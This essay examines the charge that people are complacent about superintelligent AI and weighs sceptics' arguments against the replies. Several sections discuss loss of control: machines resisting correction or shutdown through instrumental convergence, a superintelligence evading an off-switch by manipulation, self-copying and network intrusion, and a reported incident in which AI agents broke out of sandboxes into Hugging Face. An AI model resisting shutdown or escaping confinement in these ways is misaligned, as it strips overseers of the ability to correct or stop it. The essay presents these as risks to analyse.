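# Complacency about superintelligent machines: why it persists and what has reduced it

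## What the charge of complacency means

Some scientists accuse researchers, companies, governments and the public of complacency about superintelligent machines. They say that people take too lightly the possible arrival of machines far more capable than themselves. Stephen Hawking, a Cambridge physicist, and Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, physicists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made this charge in a short essay with Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a standard textbook on artificial intelligence. According to Singularity Weblog's *The Hawking Fallacy Argued, A Personal Opinion*, the Huffington Post published the essay on 19 April 2014 as "Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines". A nearly identical version, the Independent's *Stephen Hawking*, followed on 1 May. The word "complacency" appears in the Huffington Post's headline but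 not in the Independent's text, and the four men never defined it.

### The 2014 essay

The four scientists wrote in response to the film *Transcendence*, then in cinemas, and opened by warning readers not to dismiss highly intelligent machines as science fiction. They pointed to self-driving cars, a computer that had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and digital assistants, and called these mere symptoms of an arms race in information technology. They wrote that the benefits could be enormous, because everything civilisation has to offer came from human intelligence, and machines might magnify it. They then discussed autonomous weapons in the near term, economic upheaval in the medium term and, finally, machines that surpass people.

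"Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines" argues that no physical law prevents anyone from arranging particles so that they compute better than the particles in a human brain do. If that is right, machines could in principle surpass human intelligence. The argument doesn't establish how hard the engineering is, or when (or whether) anyone will manage it.

In 1965 the mathematician Irving Good pointed out that machines with superhuman intelligence could repeatedly improve their own design, a process that the writer Vernor Vinge later called a "singularity". Hawking and his co-authors described this explosive transition as possible but not certain. The resulting machine might outsmart financial markets, out-invent researchers, manipulate political leaders and develop weapons that people could not understand. They wrote that the effect of AI depends in the short term on who controls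 it and in the long term on whether it can be controlled at all.

The four wrote in the Independent that if a superior alien civilisation sent word that it would arrive in a few decades, people would probably not reply, "OK, call us when you get here – we'll leave the lights on". But they said the world was responding to AI in more or less that way.

The comparison assumes the point that a doubter would most want to contest. The aliens have announced themselves, so everyone knows that they exist, that they are coming and roughly when. Nobody has a message like that about superintelligence, and a doubter may expect it to take several centuries or to come in small steps that engineers can correct as they go. The comparison does show that if people accepted that something of this size was probably on its way, it would be strange to wait until it arrived before acting. Russell developed the image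 in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. As Time recounted in a profile of him, the aliens in the book give 30 to 50 years' notice by email and get an automatic reply that humanity is out of the office. After more than 30,000 people had joined him in signing a 2023 letter that called for a pause on giant AI experiments, he told the magazine that "humanity returned to the office".

The essay ended with the complaint that little serious research on these questions took place outside four non-profit institutes: the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford (which closed in April 2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Life Institute. The Huffington Post version, whose wording the blog post *We should take Skynet seriously* reproduces, calls the institutes "small" and addresses its closing appeal to everyone, "not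 only scientists, industrialists and generals". The Independent's version has neither phrase.

They gave no figures for money or staff, so the complaint relied on readers trusting that they would know. They also had ties to the institutes they named. A University of Cambridge (2014) notice of 6 May lists Hawking, Tegmark and Russell as members of the Cambridge centre's advisory board, and Tegmark was a founder of the Future of Life Institute. The Future of Humanity Institute posted the sentence about scarce research on its website. These ties don't make the complaint false. A board member of one of the few groups in a field is well placed to see how few there are, but also has a reason to want more money for the field.

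### How readers received it

In *What's the big deal with artificial intelligence?*, a short item for the bioethics site BioEdge, Symons judged that the essay had received only modest attention, although two major publications had run it. He cited James Hamblin of the Atlantic, who suggested that such abstract dangers did not concern people, and quoted his line about already having a hundred thousand worries: "Do I seriously need to add to that a singularity?"

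Others answered with hostility. Singularity Weblog recounts that one enthusiast for advanced AI coined the term "Hawking Fallacy" for any fearful reaction to it, and held that such a machine would almost certainly be benevolent and bring abundance. Calling a fear a fallacy, like calling someone complacent, attributes an opinion to a fault in the person who holds it, and neither label helps establish how large the risk is.

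People's reasons for dismissing the risk also changed. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* recalls that people at first dismissed the subject as a concern of internet cranks. After Hawking, Bill Gates and Elon Musk spoke up, the objection became that some academics and businessmen might believe this, but no real expert in the field did. This is one partisan's memory, not a measurement, but the later objection is hard to reconcile with the 2014 essay, because Russell, one of its co-authors, was clearly a real expert. In January 2015, Hawking, Musk and dozens of AI experts signed an open letter asking for the kind of research that Hawking and his co-authors had found missing.

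### Superintelligence, existential risk and loss of control

A superintelligence is an AI system that outperforms humans at essentially all intellectual tasks. The popular explainer site Wait But Why (2015) defined it more loosely as AI "that’s way smarter than any human, across the board", and distinguished it from artificial general intelligence, which only has to match a human across the board. A program that can only play chess is neither of these, even if it beats every champion.

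Some critics doubt that the term "superintelligence" means anything. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) responds to one of them, Fearon, who asks how anyone can define something that, by hypothesis, nobody can yet conceive of. The paper answers that viruses were also hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare turned out to be a real danger. This shows that inconceivable things can be dangerous, but not that superintelligence will be. A better reply is that the definition describes what the system can do, not how it works. A person can recognise that a machine has beaten the best humans at mathematics, strategy and persuasion without any idea of how it thinks.

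An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. People could survive such a loss, for example if civilisation collapsed and never recovered. A war that killed millions would be a catastrophe, but not an existential one if humanity recovered.

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. Official definitions differ. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), describes humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses a stricter definition, under which one or more systems must operate outside anyone's control and regaining control must be extremely costly or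 impossible. If a company failed for a weekend to shut down one of its models and then succeeded, it would arguably have lost control under the European definition but not under the stricter one. Whether an event has confirmed the warnings can therefore depend on the definition used.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the severe version could happen only if AI systems had capabilities that could undermine human control, were inclined to use them harmfully, and operated in a setting that gave them the opportunity. Experts disagree widely about how likely that is.

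People can also lose control of AI systems that don't rebel. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts as loss of control both cases in which AI systems actively undermine human control and cases in which people passively cede it. It notes that people might also cause loss of control by deliberately releasing highly agentic systems, which pursue goals with little supervision. The passive cases are especially relevant to complacency because, if people can hand over control piece by piece without much thought, inattention is part of how the harm happens as well as a reason nobody prepared for it.

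The three terms overlap but are not equivalent. People might build a superintelligence and keep it under control. They might also lose control of a system well short of superintelligence and suffer damage that they later repair. The 2014 warning concerned the case in which all three terms apply.

### Four steps from hearing to acting

Responding to a danger takes four steps: becoming aware of the risk, believing it is real, giving it priority, and acting on it. People can overcome complacency at one step and still be complacent at the next.

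Owen, a plumber, is aware of the claim that AI might threaten humanity. He has seen the headlines and a couple of films, and he would tell a pollster that he had heard it, but he has never wondered whether it was true.

Halima, a pharmacist, believes there is perhaps one chance in twenty that advanced AI ends in disaster for everyone. But when asked what the government should deal with, she talks about hospital waiting lists, rents and her son's school, and doesn't mention AI. Hamblin's line about the hundred thousand other worries could also apply to her.

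Piet, a retired engineer, gives AI priority. Researchers measure priority as salience, meaning how high an issue ranks among the problems people think are important, and Piet ranks AI near the top. He reads about it and talks about it at length to his family, but he votes, spends his money and uses his spare time as he did before.

Ruth has acted by dropping a comfortable line of research to work on keeping AI systems under control and by writing to her member of parliament twice. Other forms of action include a donation, a vote, a law, and a company's decision to hold back a product.

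The steps form a rough order, but people can skip one. A legislator may vote for an AI safety bill because she worries about jobs or faked videos, and so act on the risk without believing in it. Belief also comes in degrees. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a hundred might rank it above every other concern because so much is at stake, while Halima, who puts it at one in twenty, does not treat it as a priority.

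The 2014 essay contained two complaints, one about belief (the remark about science fiction) and one about action by researchers and their funders (the remark about four institutes). A change in one would be weak evidence of a change in the other.

### Why the word is disputed

Owen has a neighbour, a software engineer, who has read the main books on the subject. She expects AI to improve gradually and engineers to fix each fault as it appears, so she concludes that the existential risk is tiny. If a pollster asked the two of them whether they worried about superintelligence, they would give the same answer. But she is a sceptic, someone who argues that the existential risk from AI is small or remote, or that the question is badly posed, and it would be odd to call her complacent.

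In ordinary use, "complacency" presupposes that the danger deserves more concern than it gets, so anyone who uses the word has already taken a side. Nobody calls people complacent for not worrying about the sun's eventual death. A more neutral definition of complacency is unconcern or inaction about superintelligence that does not come from having weighed the risk. On this definition, Owen is complacent even if the risk turns out to be nil, because he did not weigh it and was right only by luck, while his neighbour, who did weigh it, is not complacent even if she turns out to be badly wrong.

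Some experts have considered reasons for dissenting from warnings about existential risk. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used an ensemble of language models to extract the reasoning behind opinions that guests gave on Lex Fridman's interview podcast. They found 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. They then paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones from different speakers and classed 82% of the 9,182 pairs as real contradictions, compared with 37% for the debate on jobs. The two camps disagreed about forecasts and about what causes what, but rarely about current facts.

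Inattention doesn't explain the disagreement between Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher and prominent sceptic, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control of a superintelligence is impossible. Both treat extinction as unacceptable, and they agree on the present state of the technology. They disagree about how fast AI will become more capable and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun expects countermeasures to keep pace with each advance, as he says they always have. Yampolskiy replies that with an existential risk there is no second chance.

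The study can't show how common such dissent is, because podcast guests have thought about their subject, or at least prepared to talk about it, and most people haven't. Koçak and colleagues also analysed only what speakers said, which may differ from their actual reasons. For 76% of the conclusions, the models had to supply at least one premise the speaker had left unstated.

A person may also partly believe in the risk but decide, after thinking it over, not to prioritise it or act on it. In an IEEE Spectrum interview, Tegmark responded to LeCun's argument that it was premature to research safety mechanisms because nobody knew what form a superintelligent AI would take. Tegmark said that not knowing what will go wrong is no reason not to think about it. Both men had plainly considered the question, and they disagreed about when the work becomes useful. *Examining Popular Arguments Against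 AI Existential Risk* (2025) reconstructs another argument for low priority, the Argument from Human Frailty. It holds that present-day AI, combined with human recklessness and error, is likely to do serious harm well before anyone can build a superintelligence, so money and attention should go to present-day AI. The human frailties include complacency about what a technology can do, so sceptics can make the same charge against people who trust a limited machine too much.

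Harder cases lie in between. Tegmark renewed the charge in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (2023), complaining of denial, mockery and resignation. People often mock an argument instead of weighing it. But a resigned person may have thought hard and decided that nothing he does will help. He is inactive, but calling him complacent misses what is wrong, if anything is. Halima may have quietly judged that hospitals matter more, or she may never have compared the two. Her silence about AI is consistent with both. The best available sign that a person has weighed the argument is that he can say which part he rejects and what would change his mind, and finding that out takes more than a yes-or-no question.

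Each kind of evidence covers only some of the steps. Sceptics' writings and surveys of AI researchers are evidence about belief and about whether doubters have weighed the risk. Psychological theory doesn't measure any of the steps, but it offers possible reasons why people fail to move from one to the next. Opinion polls can measure awareness and belief, and also priority if they ask people to rank AI against other problems. Message tests, in which researchers show people different texts and compare the responses, mainly detect changes in belief and stated priority. Records from before and after a campaign, or after an incident in which an AI system did something its developers had not authorised, can show changes in awareness and salience, and occasionally in action. Government action can be tracked through the legislative record.

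## The arguments sceptics give, and the replies

Five years before Hawking and his co-authors complained of neglect, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main American society of AI researchers, had looked into the long-term dangers of AI and found little to fear. Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher who was then AAAI's president, set up a panel in 2008 and co-chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including the co-chairs. They discussed the subject by email and phone for several months, then met at Asilomar, California, in February 2009.

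### Dismissals from 2009 to 2016

*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, in which machines design ever better machines, and about large-scale loss of control. It also reported a suggestion that researchers tell outsiders how unlikely such outcomes were and explain "the overall comfort of scientists in this realm".

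The panel's members had reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion, and they wanted more research on how to understand and verify what complex systems might do. But the interim report gives their opinion without their reasoning. It contains no probability estimate and no argument against Irving Good's idea that machines could improve their own design. The closest it comes to a reason is a remark that AI scientists found their progress "somewhat disappointing in its pace".

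In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about five years after the panel, Selman recalled that its members had seen no great urgency, partly because the warnings came from outside the field and sounded alarmist. He said a good fraction of AI researchers had since changed their minds, mainly because machines had at last begun to see and hear, thanks largely to neural networks, which many researchers had given up on. The field's slow pace had reassured people, and they became more concerned when it sped up, though nobody had produced a new argument about the risk.

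Andrew Ng, who had sat on the panel, gave the dismissal its most famous form. He was then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, and the interview was out by 27 February 2015, when Robohub's *The case against killer robots* (2015) reposted it. Ng said, in the copy at Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, that he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He saw no realistic path from the software of the day to anything of the kind. Human-level AI would need quite different algorithms, he thought, because translation programs had read far more parallel text than any person could and still translated much worse. The danger might be hundreds or thousands of years away, and he didn't know how to work on it productively. (The interviewer had asked about the next 40 years, and noted that Ng didn't answer.)

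Ng repeated the overpopulation comparison that December but changed the location from Mars to Alpha Centauri, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Highlights and impressions from NIPS conference on machine learning* (2015). In March he used Mars again, as Higginbotham reported in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (2016).

Ng claimed that nobody could usefully work on the danger yet, but he never claimed that it was impossible. He was rejecting it as a priority more than as a belief, so his timescale matters, and it has shrunk. In March 2026, according to the headline of QOSHE's *Andrew Ng Says AGI Is Decades Away* (2026), he said artificial general intelligence was decades away. The two statements aren't about exactly the same event, since in 2015 he was talking about AI that turns evil. Still, if people expected to settle Mars within decades, it would be odd to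 call planning for it unproductive.

The third early example came from Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which commissions a panel report every few years. In its first report, in September 2016, the panel found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humankind, because nobody had built machines with lasting goals and intentions of their own, or was likely to soon. Giving that reason made the report more useful than the 2009 statement, because readers can tell what would have to change for the conclusion to no longer hold. But the report was not an independent second opinion. Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, traced the project's roots to the AAAI panel, and Peter Stone, who chaired the 2016 report, had been a member of that panel.

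### Attempts to classify the objections

People who reject sceptics' arguments have done most of the work of collecting them. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) lists about 35 objections in six groups: priorities, technical matters, safety research, ethics, bias and miscellaneous. Yampolskiy argued that anyone who rejects the risks of existing systems is in denial, but that doubt about superintelligence counts as scepticism because no such system exists to test.

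That is a fair concession, but he measures both against the "scientific consensus" of the AI safety community, most of whose members presumably joined it because they were worried. He also discounts most AI researchers as experts in the wrong subject, so few dissenters could pass both tests. He gives the 2009 panel as an example of denial, quoting it at length but stopping one sentence before its call for more research.

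*AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) went further and sorted objections by the mistake each one involves, under headings such as "Crux of Time Illusion". This scheme leaves no room for valid objections. The two surveys are useful for finding out what sceptics have argued, but they are a poor guide to whether the sceptics were right.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Ethics and Information Technology, March 2026) covers only three arguments but breaks each into numbered premises, so a reader can see which one to dispute. It too argues against the sceptics, and one of its seven contributors works at the Future of Life Institute. It addresses arguments common in the press and doesn't claim that any particular critic holds every premise.

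### Superintelligence is impossible or far off

Few sceptics argue that superintelligence is impossible. Yampolskiy observes that most people in this camp give it a very small chance rather than none. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning and professor emeritus at Berkeley, did not call it impossible either in October 2026. When Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, suggested that he thought the concept absurd, Jordan replied that it was "not absurd" but a science-fiction term, and very harmful once it becomes the dominant way of talking about AI.

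Yann LeCun makes a more specific case for "far off", based on quantities of data. Kienthuc's *Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh* gives his figures. Developers train a typical large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, on about 20 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. At three bytes each, that makes 60 terabytes, which is more text than anyone could ever read. A four-year-old has been awake for some 16,000 hours, and if the eyes send the brain two megabytes a second, the child has already taken in around 100 terabytes by sight. LeCun concludes that text can't teach a machine how the physical world works, and that making language models bigger won't bring them to human level.

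The comparison is striking but loose. Bytes measure volume, and most of what an eye sends in one second repeats what it sent the second before, while a page of text may condense years of someone's work. Even if LeCun is right, he has ruled out only one approach. He left Meta to found AMI Labs, where he is working on another, and his success would weaken the claim that superintelligent machines are far off.

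LeCun has also added exceptions to his position. The Korean journalist 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, quotes him telling a meeting in Seoul on 12 October that today's AI only reproduces knowledge that people have already built up, except in mathematics and software development. These exceptions are awkward for his position because researchers build AI out of mathematics and software, and a machine that was original in both would start Good's chain of self-improvement.

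A claimed proof challenged the exception for mathematics the next month. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had worked with Claude, the company's AI model, to prove the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* described the proof as unverified. Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports LeCun's reply that it was a strange superintelligence that still couldn't drive everywhere unaided, when most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours. One reader objected that the 17-year-old had already had 17 years of training, a point similar to the one LeCun had made about the four-year-old.

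LeCun is right that a system isn't superintelligent, in the sense of outperforming people at essentially everything, if it beats them at mathematics but falls behind an eight-year-old in a kitchen. But a machine wouldn't have to meet that definition to be dangerous. One that excelled at software, planning and persuasion could do a great deal of harm even if it couldn't do simple household tasks.

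Critics of the "far off" argument mostly reply that distance is no reason to wait. Yampolskiy points out that making a superintelligence safe may take longer than building one, and that one may arrive earlier than expected. Russell attacked the Mars comparison in a passage that Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote. He argued that people are already spending heavily on ever more capable AI, so a better comparison is a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people will breathe there. Ng could answer that engineers know what people need to breathe, whereas nobody in 2015 knew what it would take to make a superintelligence safe. That answer was reasonable then, but it gets weaker as researchers gain relevant systems to study.

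Bengio replies that human extinction would be so bad that even a 1% chance of it is unacceptable (quoted in Fortune, 2025). If he is right, sceptics have to show that the chance is negligible, which is much harder than showing that it is low. LeCun accepts that burden. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping people out. Yampolskiy goes too far when he multiplies a tiny probability by the infinite value of the universe, because the same calculation would make any imaginable disaster an emergency.

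Some of the people closest to the work now give dates. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, thinks the chance of an AI takeover would be roughly even if laboratories build as fast as they can, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026). Hinton, reporting on Christiano's lectures that November, said it could come within 18 months. In September Christiano had put the chance of catastrophic loss of control at 15% over three years. These are personal estimates, and neither man has published a calculation that others could check. They don't establish that superintelligence is near, but they do refute the claim that nobody who understands the technology expects it soon.

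Recent progress has weakened this argument more than the others. In 2015 a well-informed person could reasonably think superintelligence was centuries away, and Ng's translation example was decent evidence for that view. The part that survives is LeCun's narrower claim that language models will stall before they reach superintelligence. That claim will probably face a clear test within a few years.

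### People can switch it off, or decline to build it

Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice an AI trying to exterminate them and turn off the computers. Steven Pinker, the Harvard psychologist, said of a doomsday computer, "don't build one." *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* combines these remarks with a 2023 essay by Blake Richards and three co-authors into what it calls the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument.

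The Richards essay has the strongest arguments. It argues that a superintelligence would need electricity, chips and data centres, all of which people supply, so it would have reason to keep humanity going, much as people have reason to keep the plants that make their oxygen. It couldn't do without people until the whole economy was automated, and long before then people would have many chances to stop. They could decline to build a superintelligence, refuse to automate the supply chain, keep the system away from weapons, or shut it down.

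The reply treats the checkpoints before the machine exists separately from those after. Once the machine exists, according to the paper, it could earn money on financial markets, manipulate people, break into military networks and store copies of itself in many places, so the switch would no longer work. Part of this follows from the definition. If "superintelligence" means something better than people at every kind of planning and persuasion, it would out-plan the person at the switch. But the definition doesn't settle whether it could physically replace a power station or a chip factory, and Richards and his co-authors have a point there. How long the machine would depend on such facilities, and what it could get people to do for it meanwhile, are separate questions.

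The checkpoints before the machine exists are sounder, but they depend on people. Developers would have to recognise that they were about to build something dangerous, and new abilities have often surprised them. Competitors would also all have to hold back. When the 2023 open letter asked laboratories to pause for six months, none did.

The argument therefore shows only that people can prevent the disaster, which hardly anyone disputes, but its proponents offer it as a reason to expect that people will. Pinker's opponents have now adopted his advice as policy. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence. Schmidt has also changed his position, and by 2023 he was calling AI an existential risk, although he had misuse by people in mind.

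Progress in AI has left the logic of these arguments unchanged, but it has made people less likely to use the early checkpoints, because with each advance, whoever stops first gives up more.

### Intelligence does not bring a drive to dominate

In a Facebook post that Yampolskiy quotes at length, LeCun argued that people want power because evolution made them that way, and that nobody has to build the same desire into a machine. He counted the desire to control resources and influence others among the "drives that have been built into us by evolution for our survival". He also addressed the objection that such drives might appear by themselves as a means to some other end, so that a robot told to fetch coffee would flatten everything in its way and stop anyone from turning it off. LeCun replied that to build that robot, people would have to be brilliant engineers and at the same time "extremely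 stupid and careless engineers" who left out every obvious safeguard.

His opponents grant the point about evolution. Their argument, which philosophers call instrumental convergence, needs no lust for power. It goes in steps:

- Whoever sets a machine a goal will find it hard to state exactly what they want, as King Midas did when he asked for everything he touched to turn to gold.
- Almost any goal is easier to reach if the machine keeps running, has more resources and keeps its goal unchanged.
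- A capable planner will therefore tend to protect all three, whatever its goal is.
- When people notice the mistake and try to correct the machine, they will be in its way.

The third step is the weak one. It describes an ideal planner that pursues one goal without limit, and it is unclear how closely the systems companies train resemble one. Training might equally give a machine the habit of stopping when told to. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, has said that she doesn't believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values. She may be right, but developers would want to know whether she is before they switched the system on.

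LeCun's recent remarks about safeguards are hard to reconcile with his older ones. In July 2026 agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) belonging to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun told Forlini that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do", and that the sandboxes meant to confine them were "leaky and horribly designed". He called such incidents entirely preventable. If he is right, machines with no wish to dominate anyone caused real damage by following instructions, and people skilled enough to build them were careless about confining them. He had earlier thought this combination too silly to happen. The episode was not existential, and better sandboxes may well be possible, but his explanation doesn't support the idea that talented engineers can be relied on to put in the obvious safeguards.

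Yampolskiy adds that someone might build a malevolent machine on purpose, and he thinks this settles the matter. That possibility does mean that machines being harmless by default wouldn't be enough, but such a person might still be unable to overcome everyone else's defences.

The conceptual part of the dispute has changed little in ten years, because it concerns how goals relate to means, and no new model can settle that. The sceptics' case has weakened on the practical question of whether builders will take enough care.

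### The subject distracts from present harms

AI already produces misinformation, biased decisions and invasions of privacy, and some critics think talk of extinction draws attention away from these harms. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher, has called the talk a diversion by people who put large sums into AI companies. A 2023 editorial in Nature argued that such talk also feeds an arms race between nations and lets a narrow group of executives run the debate. The argument is about priorities, so even someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in twenty could accept it.

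*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* breaks the argument into four claimed effects of extinction talk: it raises investment and hype, puts executives in charge of policy debates, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and shifts legislators' attention there too. The paper then looks for each effect. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the launch of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than the warnings. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed the one on catastrophic risk. Internet searches on AI ethics held steady or grew as the warnings became more prominent, as did funding for the organisations that work on it.

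This answers the sweeping version of the claim, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Interest in ethics might have grown faster without the competition, and search figures can't show whether it would have. Testing that requires an experiment on how people respond to the two kinds of message, and researchers have now run some. The paper concedes that some trade-offs are real. Removing racial bias from training data does nothing to stop a system from escaping control, and a regulator has limited staff.

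Recent events haven't obviously helped the critics. Axios noted in September 2026 that Americans had been souring on AI over jobs, electricity bills and data centres long before extinction became a mainstream subject, so those worries evidently got attention. But AI progress doesn't settle this question, because the answer depends on how newspapers, voters and legislators divide their attention.

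The Argument from Human Frailty comes from the same concern with immediate problems. It assumes that AI becomes catastrophic only through human failings. LeCun's explanation of the Hugging Face break-in as the result of bad oversight and bad design fits this assumption. The paper's objection is that the claim is too easy to satisfy. If handing research to machines and combining two harmless discoveries without thinking both count as frailty, then every technological accident is due to frailty, and the claim doesn't help anyone decide what to do. Anyone who asks which frailties matter most has to study the extreme scenarios that the argument was supposed to let them ignore.

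### The warnings are hype that serves the companies

Ng now makes a different argument from the one about Mars. In October 2023 he said that some large companies would rather not compete with open-source AI, "so they're creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" (SiliconANGLE, 2023). Anybody can download and modify open models, and strict safety rules would affect them most. LeCun makes the same charge against Anthropic in particular. After the company announced that it had found a large AI-driven cyberattack, he accused it of using questionable studies to frighten legislators, and Donald Trump's adviser David Sacks spoke of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*.

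LeCun has at least one good example. In July 2023 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told American lawmakers that a company can monitor a closed model, but nobody can recall an open one after its release. Jagran's *AI के भविष्य पर छिड़ी बहस* reports that LeCun circulated the video again in November 2026. Amodei's point may be true, but a company that sells closed models would also want lawmakers to believe it.

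The charge that warnings about AI are marketing peaked in September 2026. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading laboratories of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads one of Anthropic's alignment teams, backed him and put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Axios reported that many people took Hubinger's post for calculated "fear marketing", because Anthropic was weeks from selling shares to the public at a value that might reach $2 trillion. Harici's *Researcher quits Anthropic and warns AI firms gamble with lives* (2026) reports that Coxon had insisted the fears were not a marketing strategy, and that senior people who sounded cautious in public voiced them in private. His is one account, and outsiders can't easily check what people say in private. Jordan suspects that young employees who resign enjoy feeling important.

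Warning that AI is dangerous would be an odd way to sell it. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* points out that tobacco and oil companies played down the harm their products did. Similarly, whistleblowers have alleged that OpenAI used restrictive agreements to keep staff from alerting regulators. LeCun told Forlini that saying AI could kill everyone was "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". He can also hold that the warnings are self-interested if they hurt the industry as a whole but help Anthropic against open competitors, though he then has to explain why so many people outside Anthropic give them too.

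Cal Newport, a computer scientist and writer, is a sceptic who thinks the employees' belief is a sincere mistake rather than a marketing plan. *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* traces the belief to online groups that spent years asking what would happen if a rogue AI existed. After ChatGPT came out, he argues, many of them came to treat the hypothetical as a forecast. Newport also wants the authorities to intervene. *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm* calls the laboratories far too weird to be trusted to act reasonably. Someone can therefore reject the existential risk completely and still want more done about the companies than many believers do.

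A motive is a reason to trust a witness less, but it doesn't prove the witness wrong, and both sides have motives. Yampolskiy thinks that AI developers play down the danger because their salaries depend on it, and LeCun has a company whose prospects depend on language models being a dead end. It is reasonable to give less weight to what Anthropic and its rivals say and to look at the other evidence. This includes the 2014 essay, which appeared before either OpenAI or Anthropic existed, and the testimony of Hinton, who left Google in 2023 so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how that would affect the company. Better AI doesn't settle the charge of self-interest, although the larger sums at stake have made it easier to believe.

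### AI will spread slowly, like other technologies

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published the most developed sceptical position of recent years in April 2025. Their essay "AI as Normal Technology" compares AI to electricity and the internet, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. It distinguishes between inventing new methods, turning them into products, and adopting those products, which is slow. Factories took decades to get much out of electric motors, because owners had to rearrange the buildings and retrain the staff. Narayanan and Kapoor expect hospitals, banks and courts to adopt AI even more slowly, because mistakes there can do serious harm and regulators are watching. That would give society time to notice problems and adapt, and they would rather make society more resilient than drastically limit who may build AI.

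These sceptics also distinguish capability from power. A system may be very clever and still have no authority to move money or give orders, and people decide how much authority it gets. If the sceptics are right, the existential danger lies mostly in that decision.

LeCun also argued in Seoul that AI develops gradually across many fields, so a machine with superhuman powers can't suddenly appear and rule humanity. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy answer that a gradual rise might still take only ten or twenty years, which is little time to rewrite laws and retrain professions. Owen's neighbour, the software engineer, expects each fault to be fixed, which assumes that the fixes will keep pace.

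A more serious difficulty is that slow adoption protects only against harms that arrive through adoption, and an intelligence explosion could happen without it. A laboratory that uses its own models to design better ones doesn't need to persuade a hospital board to adopt them. OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face from a sandbox, without any customer deploying them. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that research has its own bottlenecks, such as experiments that take months whoever designs them, and that an inventive machine still lacks power until somebody grants it. Their first point is an empirical bet that AI progress could overturn. Their second assumes that machines will have only the access people mean to give them, which was not true of OpenAI's agents in July.

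In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor set out the limits of their view in a statement of common ground with the *AI 2027* forecasters, whose scenario has superintelligence arriving within a few years. The two groups agreed that AI able to do nearly everything people can do would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it soon, and that nobody has solved the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend. They disagree mainly about timing. Narayanan and Kapoor have a stronger position on this than Ng had in 2015, because they can be right about how slowly hospitals and banks adopt AI however capable the models become.

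LeCun told the same audience that developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft if people set proper safety standards. Aircraft are safe because engineers know how they fail and regulators can ground them. Hubinger, whose job is to find equivalent safeguards for AI, says that Anthropic still has no plan for keeping a superintelligence under human control.

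## Psychological and social explanations of dismissal

Unlike LeCun and Narayanan, Owen, the plumber who has heard of the risk but never wondered whether it was real, has no argument for a critic to answer. There are presumably many more people like him than like them. People who want to explain his unconcern look for causes, such as habits of thought, the behaviour of those around him, or something he stands to lose by worrying.

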